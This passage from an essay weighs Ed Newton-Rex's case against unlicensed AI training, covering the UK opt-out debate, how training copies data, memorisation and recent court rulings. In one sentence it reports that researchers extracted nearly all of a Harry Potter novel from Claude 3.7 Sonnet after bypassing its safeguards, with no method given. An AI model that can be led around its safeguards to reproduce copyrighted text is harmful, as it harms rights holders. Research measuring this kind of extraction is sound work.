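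If the leading models are trained abroad anyway, a British licensing requirement does little for British artists. It mainly affects small firms that adapt an existing model with specialist data, which the government found were less able to move the work overseas. Those firms would pay for their data while OpenAI relied on American law. To solve this, Newton-Rex wants Britain to press other governments on the Berne Convention, a copyright treaty that the United States and China have also signed, which forbids exceptions that unreasonably prejudice authors' interests. If the major AI countries all required licences, developers could not avoid them by training elsewhere. This is unlikely to happen soon, because the American government is now arguing for fair use in court.

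Australia shows how easily such a coalition could break up. Selhi cited it to the Lords as a model because it had ruled out an exception in October 2025 and she had heard that licensing increased afterwards. A year later, IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026) reported on a leaked Australian plan for an exception with an opt-out.

### The opt-out compromise

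Under an opt-out, owners must object in a form that software can read. Most who object this way use robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers to keep away. Website owners adopted it in the 1990s to manage search engines, and crawler operators follow it voluntarily.

Newton-Rex's main complaint is that nobody can opt out every copy of a work, and he bases this on experience. He told the Communications and Digital Committee that choirs buy his sheet music, perform it and broadcast the recordings without contacting him. He adds in *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs* that labels attached to the work itself are often lost when it is copied. X, for example, strips them from shared images.

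He also argues that few people use opt-outs. In July 2024 the web company Cloudflare found that only 16 percent of its 100 most visited sites blocked AI crawlers, as did 8.8 percent of the top 1,000. Yet in surveys more than 90 percent of British visual artists, and of musicians in Australia and New Zealand, wanted to be paid when their work is used for training. Newton-Rex attributes the gap to people not knowing that they can opt out, or how. That is surely part of the reason, but he also says in the same essay that a site that blocks AI crawlers may disappear from AI-powered search. Some owners probably know about the opt-out but don't use it because of that risk, which makes low take-up an even worse guide to consent.

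Objecting to training does not affect models that already exist. No scheme has required developers to withdraw a model and retrain it without the objector's work. GPT-4 became generally available to developers a year after its training ended, and a company may keep selling a model for years after that. People who have downloaded an open model can use it indefinitely.

The other side's best reply is the Tony Blair Institute's design for a stronger opt-out. Developers would have to check whether a work's owner had objected anywhere, even if the copy they found carried no objection. Artists could record their wishes in a shared registry, and software would match copies to the originals, as YouTube's Content ID does with videos. Developers would repeat the check each time they trained a model, so a late objection would still apply to the next model. The institute adds that consumers soon abandon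 old models. The version of GPT-3.5 that first powered ChatGPT was gone within a couple of years.

A central registry would fix much of what is wrong with robots.txt. But Newton-Rex had already argued against one, saying that matching software misses altered copies, live bootlegs, and compositions or lyrics used in someone else's recording. He is right that it would miss some, but a system that caught most copies would still be much better than the present one.

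Developers are a bigger obstacle to a strong opt-out. OpenAI told the UK government that checking for new objections before every training run would trap it in a cycle of verification, removal and retraining. The Onward paper warns that requiring more than established tools such as robots.txt could drive training offshore. An opt-out strong enough to meet most of Newton-Rex's objections would therefore appeal much less to the companies it was meant to attract.

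In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief that Meta paid for, the economist Biga (2026) defends the European opt-out as a balanced approach if objections follow a clear, machine-readable standard. But he also writes that easier access to data means smaller direct benefits for its owners, and that no set of rules can maximise both access and those benefits.

### What the UK government decided

The government's consultation drew 11,520 responses. Only 3 percent preferred the exception with an opt-out, while 81 percent wanted the law to require licences in all cases. Many people sent template letters written by campaigners, so these figures don't measure public opinion. Some AI developers also disliked the plan because they expected so many copyright owners to opt out that the exception would be of little use.

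Ministers backed away from the opt-out copyright exemption in stages. Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* traces this to May 2025, when sources close to Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, described the opt-out as one of several options. HSF Kramer's *UK Government report on copyright and AI concludes more evidence is needed* explains that in March 2026 the House of Lords recommended a licensing-first approach and rejected a commercial exception. The government dropped its preference for the opt-out the following week.

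The UK government did not adopt Newton-Rex's position instead. It said it would leave copyright law alone until it was confident that a reform would help both the economy and creators. It also decided not to intervene in the licensing market. It chose not to change the law on models trained abroad for now, because companies might withdraw those models from Britain. The government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Impact Assessment* called the economic effect of the existing law uncertain and said the law might be limiting growth.

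The government also promised to review the tools that creators can use to control their work online. In October 2026, Caroline Dinenage was still asking in her House of Commons letter when the government would publish the results.

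## Does he misdescribe how training works?

Newton-Rex opened his TED talk by accusing AI companies of "stealing the work of the world's creators". Critics reply that a model learns from its training data much as a student learns from a library, and that nobody owes an author a fee for learning from a book. Who is right depends largely on which stage of training they are talking about.

### Where the copying happens

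A developer first downloads web pages with a crawler, or takes a dataset that someone else has compiled, and stores the files on its own machines. Engineers then strip out menus and advertisements, remove duplicates, convert the text to tokens and save the result, often in several versions. The stored files and the processed versions are all copies in the ordinary sense of the word.

Even the industry accepts that developers make copies. Matthew Sinclair of the Computer & Communications Industry Association told the Communications and Digital Committee on 9 December 2025 that copyright was never intended to police learning. When Viscount Colville asked whether developers were making copies to create their databases, Sinclair agreed that they were, but called it "non-expressive copying" because the developer generally doesn't share these copies with the world. He said this was why other countries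 had text and data mining exceptions.

In the second stage, the program loads a batch of text into memory, adjusts the model's weights slightly to improve its predictions, and discards the batch. A 100,000-word novel gives the program more than 100,000 predictions to correct, and those corrections change the same weights that every other text has adjusted. Usually nobody could recover the novel from the resulting weights.

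The blogger giovanh, in an April 2025 essay, supports this with a calculation by EFF's Kit Walsh. Stable Diffusion is about four gigabytes, and Stability trained it on more than five billion images, which leaves less than one byte per image, too little to hold a compressed painting. This is a good answer to the lawsuit in which Kelly McKernan and other artists claimed that Stable Diffusion contains compressed copies of its training images. Newton-Rex cited McKernan's lost income in his talk, but he didn't claim that the model contains such copies.

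The last stage is output. Most of what a model generates doesn't closely match any single work in its training data. When an output does, it may infringe copyright regardless of what happened at the earlier stages, and critics of licensing generally agree. Sinclair told the committee that a person could breach copyright with an AI tool just as they could with traditional editing tools.

### What models memorise

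A model whose size averages one byte per training image may keep nothing recoverable of most works and nearly all of a few, especially those that appear many times in the training data. giovanh calls memorisation a bug and cites an experiment in which researchers trained an image model on a standard set of small pictures and recovered 1,280 of them, or 2.5 percent.

Language models can retain much more of a famous book. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues gave four commercial models the opening of a book, repeatedly asked them to continue, and measured how much of the book they reproduced in long, nearly word-for-word passages. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8 percent of the first Harry Potter novel. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8 percent after the researchers bypassed its safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reproduced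 4 percent.

Harry Potter is about the most favourable case for finding memorised text, since people have quoted and pirated it all over the web, so we can infer little from the result about an obscure novel. But the result disproves the general claim that models keep only patterns and not the text.

### The case that training is learning

giovanh comes closer than most critics to a direct reply to Newton-Rex, quoting the Statement on AI Training in a footnote as an example of the argument the essay rejects. It also attacks Fairly Trained by name as a front for large rights holders. Copyright, the essay argues, reserves a short list of rights to the owner, such as reproduction, and leaves everyone free to do the rest. Learning isn't on the list. Anyone who may lawfully look at a picture may study how the artist drew it, and a developer that analyses the picture with software is doing the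 same thing with a better tool. What the model keeps is mostly style, technique and facts, which copyright doesn't protect.

*Promote the Progress: Legalize Learning*, a 2025 essay published by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, goes further. It argues that copyright law shouldn't cover learning "by brains or machines" at all, so developers shouldn't need fair use to excuse it. The argument rests partly on fixation, the American rule that a copy must last for more than a moment, and on a provision that lets the owner of a computer program copy it when that is an essential step in running it. The essay proposes regulating what models produce, but not their inputs.

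The fixation argument is reasonable for the batch of text that passes through memory during training, but it doesn't work for the dataset, which the developer may keep for years. The essential-step provision covers computer programs, so it is only an analogy for novels and photographs.

Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey make a more careful argument in *Fair Learning*. They accept that developers copy whole works, but say they usually do so to get at the parts nobody owns, such as facts, ideas and the structure of language. They think copying for that purpose should normally be fair use. They are less sure about a system that learns from a work's creative expression to produce something similar, such as a new song in the style of a particular pop star. Many of the music generators Newton-Rex objects to work this way.

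*Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training*, by Edward Lee, another American law professor, traces the practice of training on large collections of copyrighted work to university researchers. This history counts against the idea that AI companies invented the practice to avoid paying artists. It doesn't settle whether a company may do commercially what a university did for research, and Newton-Rex treats the two differently. Lee also joined Matthew Sag, Pamela Samuelson and two other professors in a court brief arguing that training is fair use (Tushnet 2025, *A couple of Third Circuit amicus briefs*).

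### Newton-Rex's reply

Newton-Rex told the TED audience that it was "preposterous" to treat human learning and AI training as the same. He gave three reasons. AI companies make "multiple copies along the way", which copyright law covers. Human learners help pay for the system they learn from, because they or someone else bought the books and lessons. And a model competes with the people whose work it was trained on, at a scale no student could match. He said image generators were making an estimated 2.5 million pictures a day and song generators 10 songs a second, or 864,000 a day.

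His point about payment is weaker than it sounds. Lord Knight made the same point to Sinclair, who answered that a developer with lawful access has either paid the charge or used something free to everyone. If Anthropic buys and scans a second-hand novel, it has paid as much as any other reader of that copy. So the payment argument shows at most that a developer should buy one copy of each book, which is far less than Newton-Rex wants.

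That leaves copying and competition, which are enough to make a coherent case. The developer copied the work, copyright gives the owner control over copying, and the developer shouldn't be excused, because it used the copies to build a competitor. This argument would be just as strong if the model memorised nothing, so Walsh's calculation about bytes per image doesn't weaken it.

giovanh has a better objection, which is that nobody can separate machine learning from human learning in law, because a machine is only a tool that a person uses. A right to control training would then spread to people, and a studio could accuse an illustrator of unlicensed learning. This would be a serious danger if Parliament created a right over learning as such. But a person who looks at a painting doesn't store a file of it, and Newton-Rex's argument is about the files. British and European law already have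 special rules for computer analysis, and those rules don't restrict what people may learn by reading.

Jacqueline Charlesworth, a former general counsel of the US Copyright Office, attacks the learning analogy on technical grounds in *Generative AI's Illusory Case for Fair Use*. She says a person reads a history book for its facts and can forget the sentences, while a language model has access to the facts only through the sentences. It learns from the choice and order of the words, which in a creative work are the expression that copyright protects. She argues that training encodes this expression in the model, so developers are wrong to say they take only unprotected information.

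Charlesworth explains persuasively why developers want well-written prose and not just a list of facts. She is less persuasive if she means that a model keeps the protected expression of every work. A model can learn the usual patterns of English dialogue, which nobody owns, from the wording of a million novels.

### Is "theft" the right word?

giovanh insists that it's "definitely not 'theft'" to learn from a work. As a matter of law that would be true even if training infringed copyright. In 1985 the US Supreme Court held in *Dowling v. United States* that bootleg Elvis Presley records weren't stolen goods under a federal statute, because an infringer doesn't deprive the owner of the copyright. Newton-Rex is using the word as a campaigner, and "music theft" makes a better album message than "unlicensed reproduction".

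The word fits some developers' behaviour better than others'. Several companies took books from pirate libraries when they could have bought them. giovanh calls Meta "crooks" for this and thinks the company shouldn't be allowed to profit from the resulting model. The judge in the Anthropic case, who was otherwise sympathetic to training, also wrote of "a book it earlier stole off the internet". But Newton-Rex applies the word equally to a company that reads a public web page and one that downloads a pirated novel, which hides a difference that has mattered a great deal in court.

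### What American courts have decided

In his TED talk, Newton-Rex said that fair use was untested in the AI lawsuits and that he "entirely" agreed with the creators who thought it couldn't apply. The following June, two federal judges in California ruled on fair use, both largely in the developer's favor.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that using books to train Claude was fair use, and so was buying printed books and scanning them. Keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not fair use, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) explains. Alsup assumed for the sake of argument that the models had retained the books, but still found the training fair, partly because the authors didn't complain of any infringing output. He also accepted the analogy between training and human learning. He wrote that the authors' fear of competition was no different from a complaint that teaching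 schoolchildren to write well would produce too many competing works.

Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria said that this comparison was wrong because teaching children is nothing like building a product that lets one person generate countless competing works in very little time. He thought that a flood of such works could harm the market for the originals, an effect called market dilution, even if none of them copied a sentence. He therefore expected unlicensed training to be illegal in many circumstances. Newton-Rex makes almost exactly the same argument about scale.

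Meta won anyway, because the authors had brought no real evidence that Llama was diluting the market for their books. Even with prompts designed to extract text, their experts couldn't get more than about 50 words of any book out of Llama. In his talk, Newton-Rex mentioned an AI song that reached number 48 in the German chart and a film-maker who planned to use AI music in all his projects. Those examples wouldn't have supplied that evidence, because they show that AI music has an audience, while an author in court has to show what happened to the market for the books that the developer copied.

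#### The Anthropic settlement

After Alsup's ruling, Anthropic still faced a trial over the pirated library, with damages of up to $150,000 per work. It agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, roughly $3,000 for each of nearly half a million books. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, reports that the court approved the settlement in July 2026.

Newton-Rex mentioned Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement when he summarised the litigation in December 2025, but he left out Alsup's finding that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use. The omission is serious because anyone who heard only about the money would assume that Anthropic had paid for training without a licence, when it had paid because of how it got the books. A developer that bought and scanned every book would have won under the same ruling without any author's permission.

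He could fairly have added that the ruling doesn't resolve much. It came from one trial judge, and because the parties settled, no appeal court reviewed the part that Anthropic won. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* makes a similar point about both Californian decisions, which leave later cases to be decided on their own facts.

#### The Ross appeal

The first American appeal court to consider AI training ruled against the developer. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit upheld Thomson Reuters' victory over Ross Intelligence, a legal research start-up that Westlaw had refused a licence. Ross had trained its search engine on about 25,000 memos. Each contained a legal question and several passages from court judgments, graded by how well they answered it. The contractors who wrote the memos had copied many of the questions from Westlaw's headnotes,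 which are short summaries of the legal points in a judgment.

Ross's search engine never showed customers the headnotes, only passages from judgments, which nobody owns. The court still found that copying 2,243 headnotes wasn't fair use. Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, reports that the court called the use "minimally transformative, at best", because Ross and Westlaw both used the headnotes to help people find relevant law. Ross could have written its questions from the judgments, and the court didn't accept convenience as an excuse for copying the headnotes.

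This helps Newton-Rex because the court found copying and competition sufficient for infringement, without any memorised text or infringing output. But Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, described the case as "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and pointed out that Ross's system wasn't generative AI. Ross built one product to replace one competitor. A chatbot that writes emails and translates recipes is less of a substitute for the novels it was trained on than Ross's product was for Westlaw. A generator trained on production music in order to sell production music is a much closer substitute.

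Both sides have overstated the case's importance for their own purposes. The Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, published Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026). Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the decision a disservice to fair use. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* is more cautious, reporting that lawyers expect other courts to test the reasoning soon.

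#### The Justice Department's brief

Four weeks before the Ross decision, the US Justice Department had asked the court in the OpenAI litigation to take almost the opposite approach. According to *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026), the department's two main arguments were that training a language model is "exceedingly transformative", because the developer copies articles to build a tool and not to give people articles to read, and that market dilution is a "deeply flawed" theory. The department wants judges to assess training separately from the model's later output, and to disregard competition from new works that merely belong to the same genre.

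If the court accepts this, Newton-Rex's argument about scale will have no legal force at the training stage, however many songs a generator produces. Sag (2026), in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*, broadly agrees with the department and stresses that Chhabria's remarks on dilution weren't part of what he decided. But Sag also says the judge is free to ignore the brief. The US Copyright Office supported the dilution theory in 2025, so the government hasn't been consistent. Fischer and Flynn (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the filing surprised key agencies.

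The Third Circuit asked what Ross was training its system to do, and that question is hard to reconcile with treating training as a separate act. The Third Circuit's decisions don't bind the New York court hearing the OpenAI case, so the Supreme Court may have to settle the disagreement.

### Songs in Munich, photographs in London

European courts have paid more attention to whether the model itself is a copy. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled for GEMA, the German music rights society, against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs, which ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple prompts. The court held that the model's weights contained the lyrics, and that this was a reproduction even though they existed there only as numbers. It also held that Germany's text and data mining exception didn't apply, because storing the lyrics in the model wasn't part of analysing them.

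A week earlier, the High Court in London had reached the opposite result for Getty's photographs, finding that Stable Diffusion didn't store them. The two decisions conflict less than they seem to, because the Munich judges had evidence that the model reproduced lyrics nearly intact, while Getty didn't argue that Stable Diffusion stored its photographs.

The Munich ruling gives Newton-Rex limited support, because it applies only to works that a model has memorised, and most works in a training set aren't memorised. The court also thought the exception could cover copies that a developer makes while assembling its data, which is the stage at which he most wants to require permission.

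### Is British law already clear?

Newton-Rex says that Britain needs no new law because commercial training without a licence is already illegal. For training that takes place in Britain, his argument is the stronger one. The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 counts storing a work electronically as copying, and its research exception doesn't cover commercial research. A developer might rely on another exception, for temporary copies, but that covers only transient or incidental copies, not a dataset that engineers keep and reuse.

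Sinclair's evidence supports him here too. If training were simply learning, and learning were outside copyright, the industry wouldn't need the exception it has asked Parliament for. Vinous Ali of the Startup Coalition told the same Communications and Digital Committee session that British AI start-ups weren't training in the UK. She cited Getty's case as an example, which she said had failed partly because Stability trained its model in the United States.

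But the clear part of the law achieves little, because British copyright doesn't apply to copies made in California. Nearly every leading model is trained there and offered to customers in Britain, and the law on such models isn't clear. The Act treats an imported article as an infringing copy if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that this covered Stable Diffusion, since training it in Britain would have meant copying photographs there. The judge disagreed because she thought an infringing copy must at some point have contained a copy of the work.

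That point is now under appeal. If Getty wins, a developer could infringe British copyright by importing a model it had trained abroad without a licence, even if the model had memorised nothing. Newton-Rex says the existing law only needs enforcing, but if Getty loses, he will need Parliament to change it.
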